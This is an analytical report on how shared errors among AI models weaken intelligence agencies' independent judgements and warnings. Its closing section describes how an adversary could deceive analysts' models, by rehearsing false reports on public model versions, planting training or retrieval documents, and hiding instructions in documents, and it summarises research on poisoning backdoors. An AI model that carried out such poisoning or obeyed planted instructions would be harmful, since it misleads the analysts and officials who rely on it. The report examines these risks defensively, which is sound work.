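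Suppose there are *N* judgements whose errors all have the same variance, *σ*². Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err in step. The error of the average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[\,1+(N-1)r\,].$$

The average of *n* independent judgements would have an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

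$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of *r* = 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At that level, three judgements are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, at which ten judgements are worth 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work that Spiro cites, so three of their judgements would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

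Adding more judgements hardly helps when *r* is high, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. If each agency's troop count is typically off by 10,000, the average of three independent counts is off by about 5,800. At *r* = 0.77, the average of three counts is off by about 9,200, and the average of a thousand would still be off by about 8,800. Begin and colleagues tested this with copies of one model trading in a simulated prediction market. Going from five copies to forty left the effective number between 1.4 and 1.5 and didn't make the market more accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

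The effective number doesn't reflect errors that are constant. If every agency always counts 5,000 troops too many, averaging their counts can't remove the excess. The correlation misses this error because it measures only how errors vary around their usual level. The effective number also doesn't measure accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93 per cent of the time. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right slightly less often, at 91.5 per cent.

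### Missed warnings

For warning, the agencies' average accuracy matters less than whether at least one of them notices the danger, since that agency can dissent and alert the president. If the CIA, DIA and INR each miss 20 per cent of real attacks, and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of attacks (one in 125).

Now let their misses correlate at 0.5. A common way to calculate the result is the beta-binomial model, in which each attack has its own miss rate, *q*, that applies to all three agencies. Each agency then misses or notices the attack independently at that rate. On average *q* is still 20 per cent, but it is close to zero when the preparations are obvious and close to one when the attack looks exactly like the yearly exercise. For an average miss rate *p* and correlation *r*, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* = *p*(1 − *r*)/*r*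 and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*r*. Here these are 0.2 and 0.8, and the chance that all three miss is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\cdot\frac{a+2}{a+b+2}=0.2\times0.6\times0.733=0.088.$$

So about one in 11 attacks (8.8 per cent) get past all three agencies. This is because once one agency has missed an attack, there is a 60 per cent chance that a second also misses it, and once two have missed it, there is a 73 per cent chance that the third does too.

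The model assumes that the agencies have the same average miss rate, that every pair is equally correlated, that only *q* links them, and that no agency learns from another's warning. The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative because there seems to be no public measurement for real agencies. Across other models with the same miss rate and correlation, the chance of a joint miss ranges from 4 to 12 per cent, but even the lowest figure is five times what it would be if the agencies' misses were independent.

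*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several trained models all fail on the same case. If each model learns from its own independent data and fails with probability *q*, all *k* of them fail with probability *qᵏ*. If they share data that contain no example of some rare kind of case, they may all fail on it together, and retraining on the same data won't help much. Surprise attacks are rare, so the data are likely to lack examples of them, and a shared model could push *q* close to one for an unusual attack.

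Shared errors do help warning in one way, by reducing false alarms overall. Suppose each agency mistakes 10 per cent of exercises for attacks. An official who reacts whenever any agency warns will react to 27 per cent of exercises if the agencies are independent, but only 17 per cent under the same beta-binomial model. Independent agencies catch more attacks partly because the official gets a warning more often, including when there is no attack.

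### Accuracy or independence

A shared model may still be worth having if it is more accurate than the analysts. Suppose three independent analysts are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. Exactly two are wrong in 18.9 per cent of cases and all three in 2.7 per cent, so the majority is wrong in 21.6 per cent. Now suppose they all follow a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Each analyst is wrong much less often and the majority slightly less often, but the three are now unanimously wrong in 20 per cent of cases, more than seven times as often as before.

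An official who has to act on the majority's answer, no matter how the analysts split, should prefer the model if all mistakes are equally bad. She should often prefer the independent analysts if she can do something useful when they disagree, such as delay, collect more intelligence or take a precaution.

For example, suppose a wrong judgement costs 100 and a precaution that prevents the whole loss costs 15. The independent analysts disagree in 63 per cent of cases. If the official takes the precaution only when they disagree, it costs her 9.5 on average, and the cases in which all three are wrong add another 2.7, for a total of about 12. With the shared model she never sees a disagreement, so she must either always trust it, at an average cost of 20, or always take the precaution, at a cost of 15. On these figures, independent analysts are better whenever the precaution costs between about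 7 and 27 per cent of the loss. If it costs less than that, she should always take it, and if it costs more, the model's accuracy matters more.

The number of analysts matters too. With five independent analysts instead of three, the majority is wrong in 16 per cent of cases, which beats the model even for an official who never takes precautions. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* similarly finds that, when forecasts are combined, most members of a small group should be the most accurate kind of forecaster, while most members of a large group should be the kind whose errors are least alike. The United States has only three main all-source agencies, so accuracy deserves more weight than it would in a large group, at least if the president wants only a best guess.

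### Why agreement stops being evidence

Presidents often decide how far to trust a judgement by how many agencies share it. Suppose an attack and an exercise seem equally likely, and each analyst is right 70 per cent of the time in either case. If one analyst says "attack", the odds of an attack rise to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If three independent analysts say so, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent.

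If all three analysts follow the model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the first prediction of an attack raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The other two would repeat the model's answer whether or not the army was going to attack, so their agreement doesn't change the probability.

Even a small chance of a shared error limits what agreement can prove. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled police line-ups. They assumed a 1 per cent chance that a line-up is biased, for example because the suspect looks unlike everyone else in it, and that witnesses to a biased line-up pick him 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95 per cent certain. After the first few, each additional witness who picks him makes his guilt less certain, because eyewitnesses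 are fallible and perfect agreement among many of them suggests that the line-up was biased.

The same can happen with agencies. Suppose an attack is as likely as not, and each agency is right 80 per cent of the time, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty summary makes all of them say "attack" whether or not one is coming. If three agencies agree on an attack, its probability is 90 per cent, compared with 98 per cent without the risk of a faulty summary. If ten agree, it is only 75 per cent.

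Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how reliable real models are when they agree. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance whether one sentence followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they agreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share, so the test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat.

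A more basic objection is that analysts may err together because some questions are hard. Suppose three analysts who share nothing are each wrong on 10 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, but all three are wrong in 6.3 per cent of cases, compared with 2.7 per cent if every question were equally hard. Analysts are therefore independent in the relevant sense if they err separately on questions of the same difficulty. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions that had divided the 100 people to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Some questions may be hard only for language models, but an official whose agencies all use them would still face the shared errors.

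### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Each agency has good reason to adopt a more accurate model, even if the agencies would do better as a group without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a similar result for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

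If both firms use the algorithm, whichever goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, it would often get the recruiter's first choice, because the recruiter might have preferred somebody else. The theorem requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either is better on average than the second. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate, because better candidates are then left.

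Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. A far more accurate algorithm can be good enough to make up for the lost independence. If the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters, one firm may end up using it while the other doesn't.

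The losses can be small. In one of Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) examples the firms lose about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), that firms acting in their own interest always get at least half of the best achievable total. Their guarantee requires that rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. If rankings can be badly biased, the loss has no limit. Israeli analysts had that sort of bias in 1973, when they kept ranking "exercise" above "attack".

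The hiring model applies more directly to dividing up scarce effort than to a joint estimate. A firm that hires a candidate takes her away from the others, but all three agencies can conclude that the army will attack. When agencies divide up effort, each might assign its one free team to the most promising lead that nobody else is following. If they all rank the leads with the same AI model, the second agency to choose gets the model's second choice, and a lead that the model wrongly ranked last gets no team.

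The voting example shows that the conflict between individual and collective interest does carry over. Suppose five offices are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and can adopt the shared model, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The head of each office, judged on her own record, should adopt it. But if all five do, the majority is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, up from 16 per cent.

### Partial reliance

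Most analysts will copy the model on some questions but not all. The table covers the same three analysts, who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time alone. Each now follows the model, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time, on a randomly chosen share of questions.

| Share of questions on which each follows the model | Each analyst wrong | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Right when all three agree |
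|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 93% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 93% |
| 50% | 25% | 19.2% | 5.8% | 90% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 85% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Moderate reliance on the model makes the majority more accurate than either extreme does. Following the model on a quarter of questions captures most of this gain and barely raises the chance that all three analysts are wrong. Past the halfway point, the majority becomes slightly less accurate and unanimous mistakes become much more common. An agency that tracked only each analyst's own accuracy would see steady improvement as reliance increased.

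Larger groups can be more vulnerable to partial reliance. Albert Kao and Iain Couzin found that when a group gets too large, information that everyone shares can outweigh what individual members know (reported in Government Executive, 2017). If twenty analysts each give the model's summary some weight, they easily outvote the one who remembers how much fuel the army moves every October.

The table also assumes that analysts choose at random when to follow the model and that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A specialist who overrules the model on the army she knows best will do better than these figures. But most people rely on advice when they are unsure, and if the model tends to be wrong on those same questions, unanimous mistakes will be more common than the table shows.

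## How often different models make the same mistakes

An agency that wants a second opinion on the massed army can ask a model from another company. How much this helps depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Outsiders can't test that on the agencies' own work, but researchers have compared public models on exam questions, forecasts and data analysis. They mostly found a lot of overlap in the models' mistakes, although some of it comes from how they measured it.

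### Wrong answers in exams

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exams. The answers come from two public leaderboards, one run by the software company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, the paper counts how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Agreement over the whole exam would be a poor measure of shared mistakes, because good models agree on most questions just by being right.

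| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm, chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Chance here means that each model picks at random among the wrong options. Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine.

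Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs overlapped most. On Helm, which includes many of the well-known commercial models, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's overlap, while overlap was 13 or 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, where most models are open for anyone to download, a shared company and a shared basic design each added 7 or 8 points, and higher accuracy added about 5. An agency choosing between leading commercial models is closer to the Helm case, so changing vendor may add little independence, and insisting on the two most accurate models may reduce it.

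Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the link between models' accuracy and how often they share errors. When a key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, the study counts it as a shared error. Weaker models get more questions wrong on their own, so these cases make up a smaller share of their counted errors.

The overlap also matters when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the rest, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A manager who has a second company's model check a DIA draft could run into the same problem.

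In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some applicants deserve to be turned down everywhere, but the result is worrying for triage because 20 offices could sort the same intercepts with a variety of models and still leave a fifth of them unread by anyone.

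*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on a specialised subject. Among the models that failed a question, 87 per cent on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody knows in advance which model will do best. But an agency that took a majority vote of several models on a foreign country's laws would often reject a correct answer that at least one of them had given.

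### How much agreement is too much

Random guessing is a weak baseline for these comparisons because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Even unconnected analysts also tend to fail together on hard questions. If two unconnected models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, they should both fail on about four if the questions are equally hard, but on about 16 if all their mistakes fall among the same 25 hard questions. A researcher who ignores difficulty could therefore report 16 joint failures as four times the expected number, even though the models are unconnected.

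Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this choice can decide the result. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the leaderboard study, so the objection doesn't come from a rival camp. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method that psychologists use for school tests. It estimates the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right as

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

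where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtract this prediction from what each model actually did and see whether the remainders still correlate. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the estimate of difficulty also covers a tempting wrong option.

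When Jo and colleagues did not account for question difficulty, the models looked very alike. When they did, the correlations on Helm shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. This might mean that the models on Helm are fairly independent, or that they are so alike that the method can't detect it, because it estimates difficulty from which questions the models fail. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the method will rate the questions affected by it as hard.

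A second experiment suggests that the more worrying reading is possible. With only OpenAI's models in the data, which presumably have much in common, almost no excess agreement appeared. It emerged as the researchers added models from other companies, which sometimes correctly answered the questions OpenAI's models got wrong. The researchers also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of models, some overlap remained and seemed to follow the models' origins. They conclude that this overlap is real and that the Helm data can't settle the question.

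An official who sees three models agree needs to know how often unanimous models are wrong, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to an agency deciding what to do about these shared errors. Replacing one model with a team of analysts should help a lot if only the models find the questions they get wrong hard, but it won't help much if people find them hard too.

Kohli's test of nine models measured how hard the questions were from people's answers rather than the models' own, and it still found a lot of overlap in the models' mistakes. That is fairly good evidence that models have blind spots of their own, but the questions were about the meaning of short sentences, and the result could be different for questions about foreign armies.

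### Errors in forecasts

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than an exam is. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The outcomes were already known, but the models received only the question and some background. The correlation of 0.77 mentioned earlier is an average across the three pairs of models, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

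These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses and both always give heads a 50 per cent chance. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although both gave the best possible forecast and neither copied the other.

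More generally, suppose each forecaster knows the true probability *q* of every event, apart from some random error of their own with variance *s*². Let *u* be the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the events are. If the forecasters' own errors are unrelated, the correlation between their measured errors is

$$r=\frac{u}{u+s^2}.$$

For coin tosses, *u* is 0.25. Even if each forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of the other, *r* is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

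A rough calculation suggests how much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors could come from bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided. The three models had an average squared error of about 0.175, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community's combined forecast. If the community's error was entirely bad luck, the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their own mistakes were unrelated. To reach 0.77, their own mistakes must correlate at roughly 0.55. Three such forecasts are worth about 1.4 independent ones, slightly more than the 1.2 calculated earlier from the raw correlation.

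The estimate could be off in either direction. If the community could have done better, less of the error was luck, and the models are more alike than estimated. But the models may have lacked news that the community had. Some of their shared error would then come from missing the same news, and would shrink if they could search for that news.

The comparison with people is even less reliable. Spiro takes the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human correlations from earlier research rather than calculating it for these 568 questions. Two good human forecasters with squared errors of 0.12 each would have a correlation of about 0.7 on these questions if their own errors were unrelated and the luck was the same. So the finding that models are three to five times as correlated as people probably exaggerates the difference. The estimate that three human judgements are worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones depends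 on the same range, so it shouldn't serve as a benchmark for forecasts of this kind.

Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved somewhat towards the models' answers. They also moved towards the truth, and once the analysis allowed for that, no clear influence remained. This is weak evidence of no influence, because the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and may have had little reason to consult them, so the result may not apply to a DIA analyst whose agency has put an AI co-worker on her screen.

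### A second vendor among newer models

The models in that study are now about two years old. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini. In that test, choosing another company's model brought no more independence than choosing another Gemini. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model shared more errors with each other than the Gemini models did, though the difference was barely large enough to rule out chance.

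Frontier models also shared more errors with each other than did the smaller models that anyone can download. But models from different groups shared fewer errors than models from the same group. The downloadable models in the CIA's repository may therefore be more useful as a second opinion than analysts would expect from their scores, provided that analysts don't give them too much weight when they disagree with a better model.

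The number of vendors is therefore a poor measure of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of model families is a poor measure too, and recommends comparing how the models behave.

Forecasts by newer models are more encouraging. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller OpenAI model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They measured how far apart the models' forecasts were on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. This avoids the coin-toss problem because the measure doesn't include the outcome, but two models that both know the answer will also make similar forecasts.

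GPT-5 and Kimi gave forecasts close to Gemini's, while those of Grok 4 and the specially trained model were further away. Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best combination of five forecasts, which had two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok from the pool lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since the other could take its place. Grok contributed the most even though it was only the third most accurate on its own.

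If the pattern holds for current versions, an analyst on Maven will learn more by comparing ChatGPT with Grok than with Gemini. The study is small, though, and gives no margins of error. The researchers also picked the best team on the same questions they used to score the teams, so chance may have helped Grok. They work for a forecasting company but had no obvious reason to favour Grok.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 70 forecasters in 16 groups, where each forecaster is a particular model with a particular prompt and set of information. It tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest one in their group. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair did as well or better, and in the other five the best pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest forecaster's score. Luck may explain some of the best pairs'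 success, because each group had about 70 possible pairs on average. Still, combining two models that made all the same mistakes couldn't have improved on either one.

Adding more models didn't consistently help. Learning from past forecasts how much weight to give each model also mattered. An agency could do this only if it kept its models' forecasts and recorded what happened. Even then, surprise attacks are too rare for the agency to learn which model predicts them best.

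### Causes of the overlap

The simplest cause of shared mistakes is a common origin. In the leaderboard study, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that can also read images. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related. An agency could unknowingly buy nearly the same model from two companies.

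Shared training data is harder to study because the leading developers don't publish theirs. They all draw heavily on the public internet, so they have probably read many of the same accounts of past wars. Cohen and colleagues work out how easily a rare kind of case can go missing from shared data. If it makes up a fraction *p* of all cases and the data contain *m* cases picked at random, the chance that none of them is of the rare kind is

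$$(1-p)^m.$$

If a kind of attack occurs on average once in 1,000 cases, a collection of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 cases. There haven't been thousands of surprise attacks to collect, and governments keep the details of many near misses secret. A second vendor can't make up for the missing examples by gathering more of the same public text.

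Models may also learn people's mistakes from what people write. Spiro compared average errors across five subjects and found that, before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community and the models had overestimated the chances of events in much the same subjects. For geopolitics, both put the chance of events about 7 percentage points too high on average. If models learn these errors from people, they are a poor check on a consensus among analysts who learned from the same books.

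But this evidence is thin. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, and each figure is based on only five subject areas, with 60 questions in all for the later period. Both sets of errors are again measured against the same outcomes, so if unusually few technology questions happened to end in "yes", people and models would both appear to have overestimated technology.

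Preference training, which tunes a model towards the answers that graders prefer, is the cause of shared mistakes with the best experimental evidence, but it explains less than the title of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* suggests. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference training, measuring how strongly errors correlated between separate runs of each version.

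| Model | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A version of Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The last row is the least reliable because that model answered only 54 per cent of the two-option questions correctly before the training. A model that is mostly guessing will make different mistakes each time.

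The runs in this experiment differ mainly in which tokens the software happens to pick, so the rise in correlation means that preference training makes a model more likely to repeat itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the training also makes Claude more like GPT. Testing that would require models from two companies, each before and after preference training, and companies rarely release the earlier versions of their best models. The result applies most directly to an office where ten analysts ask one model, and it suggests that preference training makes the answers they get less independent.

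The market experiment, in which ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 forecasters, has a similar scope. Copies of a small Llama model traded on pairs of true and false answers to 50 questions at a time. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models probably make more of the same mistakes on this test because their training data includes these misconceptions.

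Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between runs of the same model. At 0.40, ten forecasts are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues gave each copy of a single small model a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, which cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any apparent loss of accuracy. Varying the prompt therefore brought the correlation nearly as low as using models from different developers.

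### Different conclusions from the same data

In longer work, even a single model can reach opposite conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave four models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba a dataset and a claim to test. The models had to plan the analysis, write the code and decide whether the data supported the claim. One claim was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some years earlier, 29 teams of human researchers had tested that claim on the same data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine didn't.

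The experiment had 4,946 runs on three datasets, with five versions of the prompt. Conclusions varied widely. On a question about television news and political views, the estimated effect was positive in some runs and negative in others. The models had included different variables and combined the years in different ways, and many of these choices were defensible.

The share of runs that supported the claim was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged the model to look for a supporting analysis than when it described the claim as implausible. Describing the claim as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. A separate model audited every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those that had looked for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

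These results seem to contradict the exam studies, but the tasks are very different. An exam question needs one choice, while an analysis needs dozens, and a small random difference early on can change the result. This variety also doesn't make the analyses independent, since averaging many runs of one model doesn't remove the mistakes it usually makes. The three claims had no agreed right answer, so Bertran and colleagues could measure disagreement but not shared error.

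The spread probably also depends on the task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents it tested as "methodologically diverse" but "empirically consistent", which suggests their different methods led to similar results. It also cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual short stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. This resembles the earlier example of three analysts who all adopt one model's list of explanations.

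Agencies may learn very little from a disagreement between their models. If DIA's model concludes "attack" and INR's concludes "exercise", the reason could be different evidence, but it could also be the wording of the two prompts or a random choice at the third step of the analysis. The agencies would have to run each analysis several times to find out. An official who wants a particular conclusion could keep running the model until she gets it, then show her colleagues only that run.

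### Questions about foreign affairs

Few studies of overlap use questions like an intelligence analyst's, but *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It gave three models political statements in many languages and matched the languages to countries. The answers in a language tended to follow opinion in the matching countries, for instance on Russia. All three models showed this pattern, and the correlations between their rankings of the countries ranged from 0.59 to 0.76.

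This is a shared slant rather than a shared error, because many of the statements presumably have no correct answer. It could still affect judgements. An American analyst who asks about the massed army in English and an allied analyst who asks in her own language might get different answers from the same model. If each then tried a second company's model, their answers would probably still differ, and each might take the second model's answer as confirmation of the first.

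*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews earlier tests of geopolitical forecasting and notes that a model tested on an old crisis may have read how it ended. Telling the model to pretend otherwise doesn't reliably work. In a study of shared errors, this knowledge would make the models look more accurate than they are and hide the mistakes they would have made together at the time. The review also cites a study in which models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. If most models do this, an agency with a GPT model and an agency with Grok could both keep calling a military buildup an exercise for too long after the fuel trucks start to move, much as Israeli analysts did in 1973.

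None of these studies uses classified work, and no public study seems to. The correlations therefore may not hold at the CIA and DIA, whose models read secret reports through different search software and answer questions that no leaderboard includes. The government may already have the data to measure the overlap itself, from the tests that compare each new Claude model with other models and with human answers. If the testers kept the results, they could count how often the models failed on the same prompts and check whether people failed on them too.

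## How adversaries can deceive the models that analysts use

Models can fail together by accident, but a foreign government can also try to make them fail. Governments have long deceived each other's analysts, usually by learning what the target already expects, feeding false evidence that fits this expectation into channels the target trusts, and adjusting the story as the target reacts.

Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception around the Normandy landings of June 1944, reinforced what German commanders already believed, because confirming a belief is much easier than creating one. The Germans expected the main invasion near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, so the Allies invented an army group in south-east England that seemed to be preparing to land there. Radio operators sent messages for it, workers built dummy landing craft, and double agents under British control reported on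 its units. The Allies could read many German messages, so they could check whether the Germans believed the story. After the landings, a double agent codenamed Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion, and they kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Some of those forces might have stayed anyway, since the Germans had expected an attack there from the start.

### Rehearsing on the public version

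Suppose a general massing an army for an attack wants it to look like the usual October exercise. He can't test his deception on a DIA analyst beforehand, so he mostly has to guess what will convince her. But if she uses a commercial model to interpret his army's intercepted calls, he can buy access to the public version through a front company, give it invented calls, and see whether it classifies them as part of an exercise. The government version probably keeps most of the public model's mistakes, so invented calls that fool one will often fool the other.

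Let *p* be the chance that any one draft fools the public model, *m* the number of drafts he tries, and *t* the chance that a successful draft also fools the government version. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, his chance of ending up with a story that works is

$$t\,[\,1-(1-p)^m\,].$$

If *p* is 5 per cent and *t* is 60 per cent, an adversary who tries 60 drafts has about a 57 per cent chance of success. If a single untested draft has a 5 per cent chance against the government version, rehearsal makes him more than ten times as likely to succeed.

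These figures are invented, and his real advantage could be much smaller. He doesn't know the agency's system prompt or the other documents the model will receive. Developers retire old commercial models, so he may no longer have access to the version on JWICS, though he can keep a downloadable model forever. A developer might notice a customer who submits thousands of fake military reports. The analyst can also reject the model's answer.

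If an adversary's false story fools one agency's model, it may work at every agency that shares the model. Using several vendors makes the adversary's task harder, but software can write and test thousands of drafts. If three agencies use models with unrelated weaknesses, and each draft has a 5 per cent chance of fooling each model, the chance that one draft fools all three is one in 8,000. The adversary would then need about 24,000 drafts for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does, and far fewer if the models' mistakes overlap, as they seem to. The adversary can't test drafts against the agencies' own prompts, secret files and staff, so differences among these may protect the agencies more than another vendor does.

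The general has several ways to get his material in front of a model, and the air gap affects each differently.

| Entry point | Access he needs | Whether the air gap helps |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the web for training | A website that the developer's software collects before training | No, since the result arrives inside the weights |
| Documents planted for retrieval | Influence over something the agency collects or imports, such as a news site or a human source | Only against someone breaking in directly |
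| Instructions hidden in documents | The same | It limits where the model can send secrets, but a skewed summary still reaches the analyst |
| Signals shaped to rank low | His own army's communications | No, since the agency collects them itself |

### Text on the web

An adversary can publish deceptive web pages but can't make a developer collect them or keep them after filtering. If the developer trains a model on them, a hash check on the finished model won't reveal the problem. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that models may take in more of this material than people do, because people get bored with repetitive or obviously fabricated text and stop reading.

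The best evidence on how much text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

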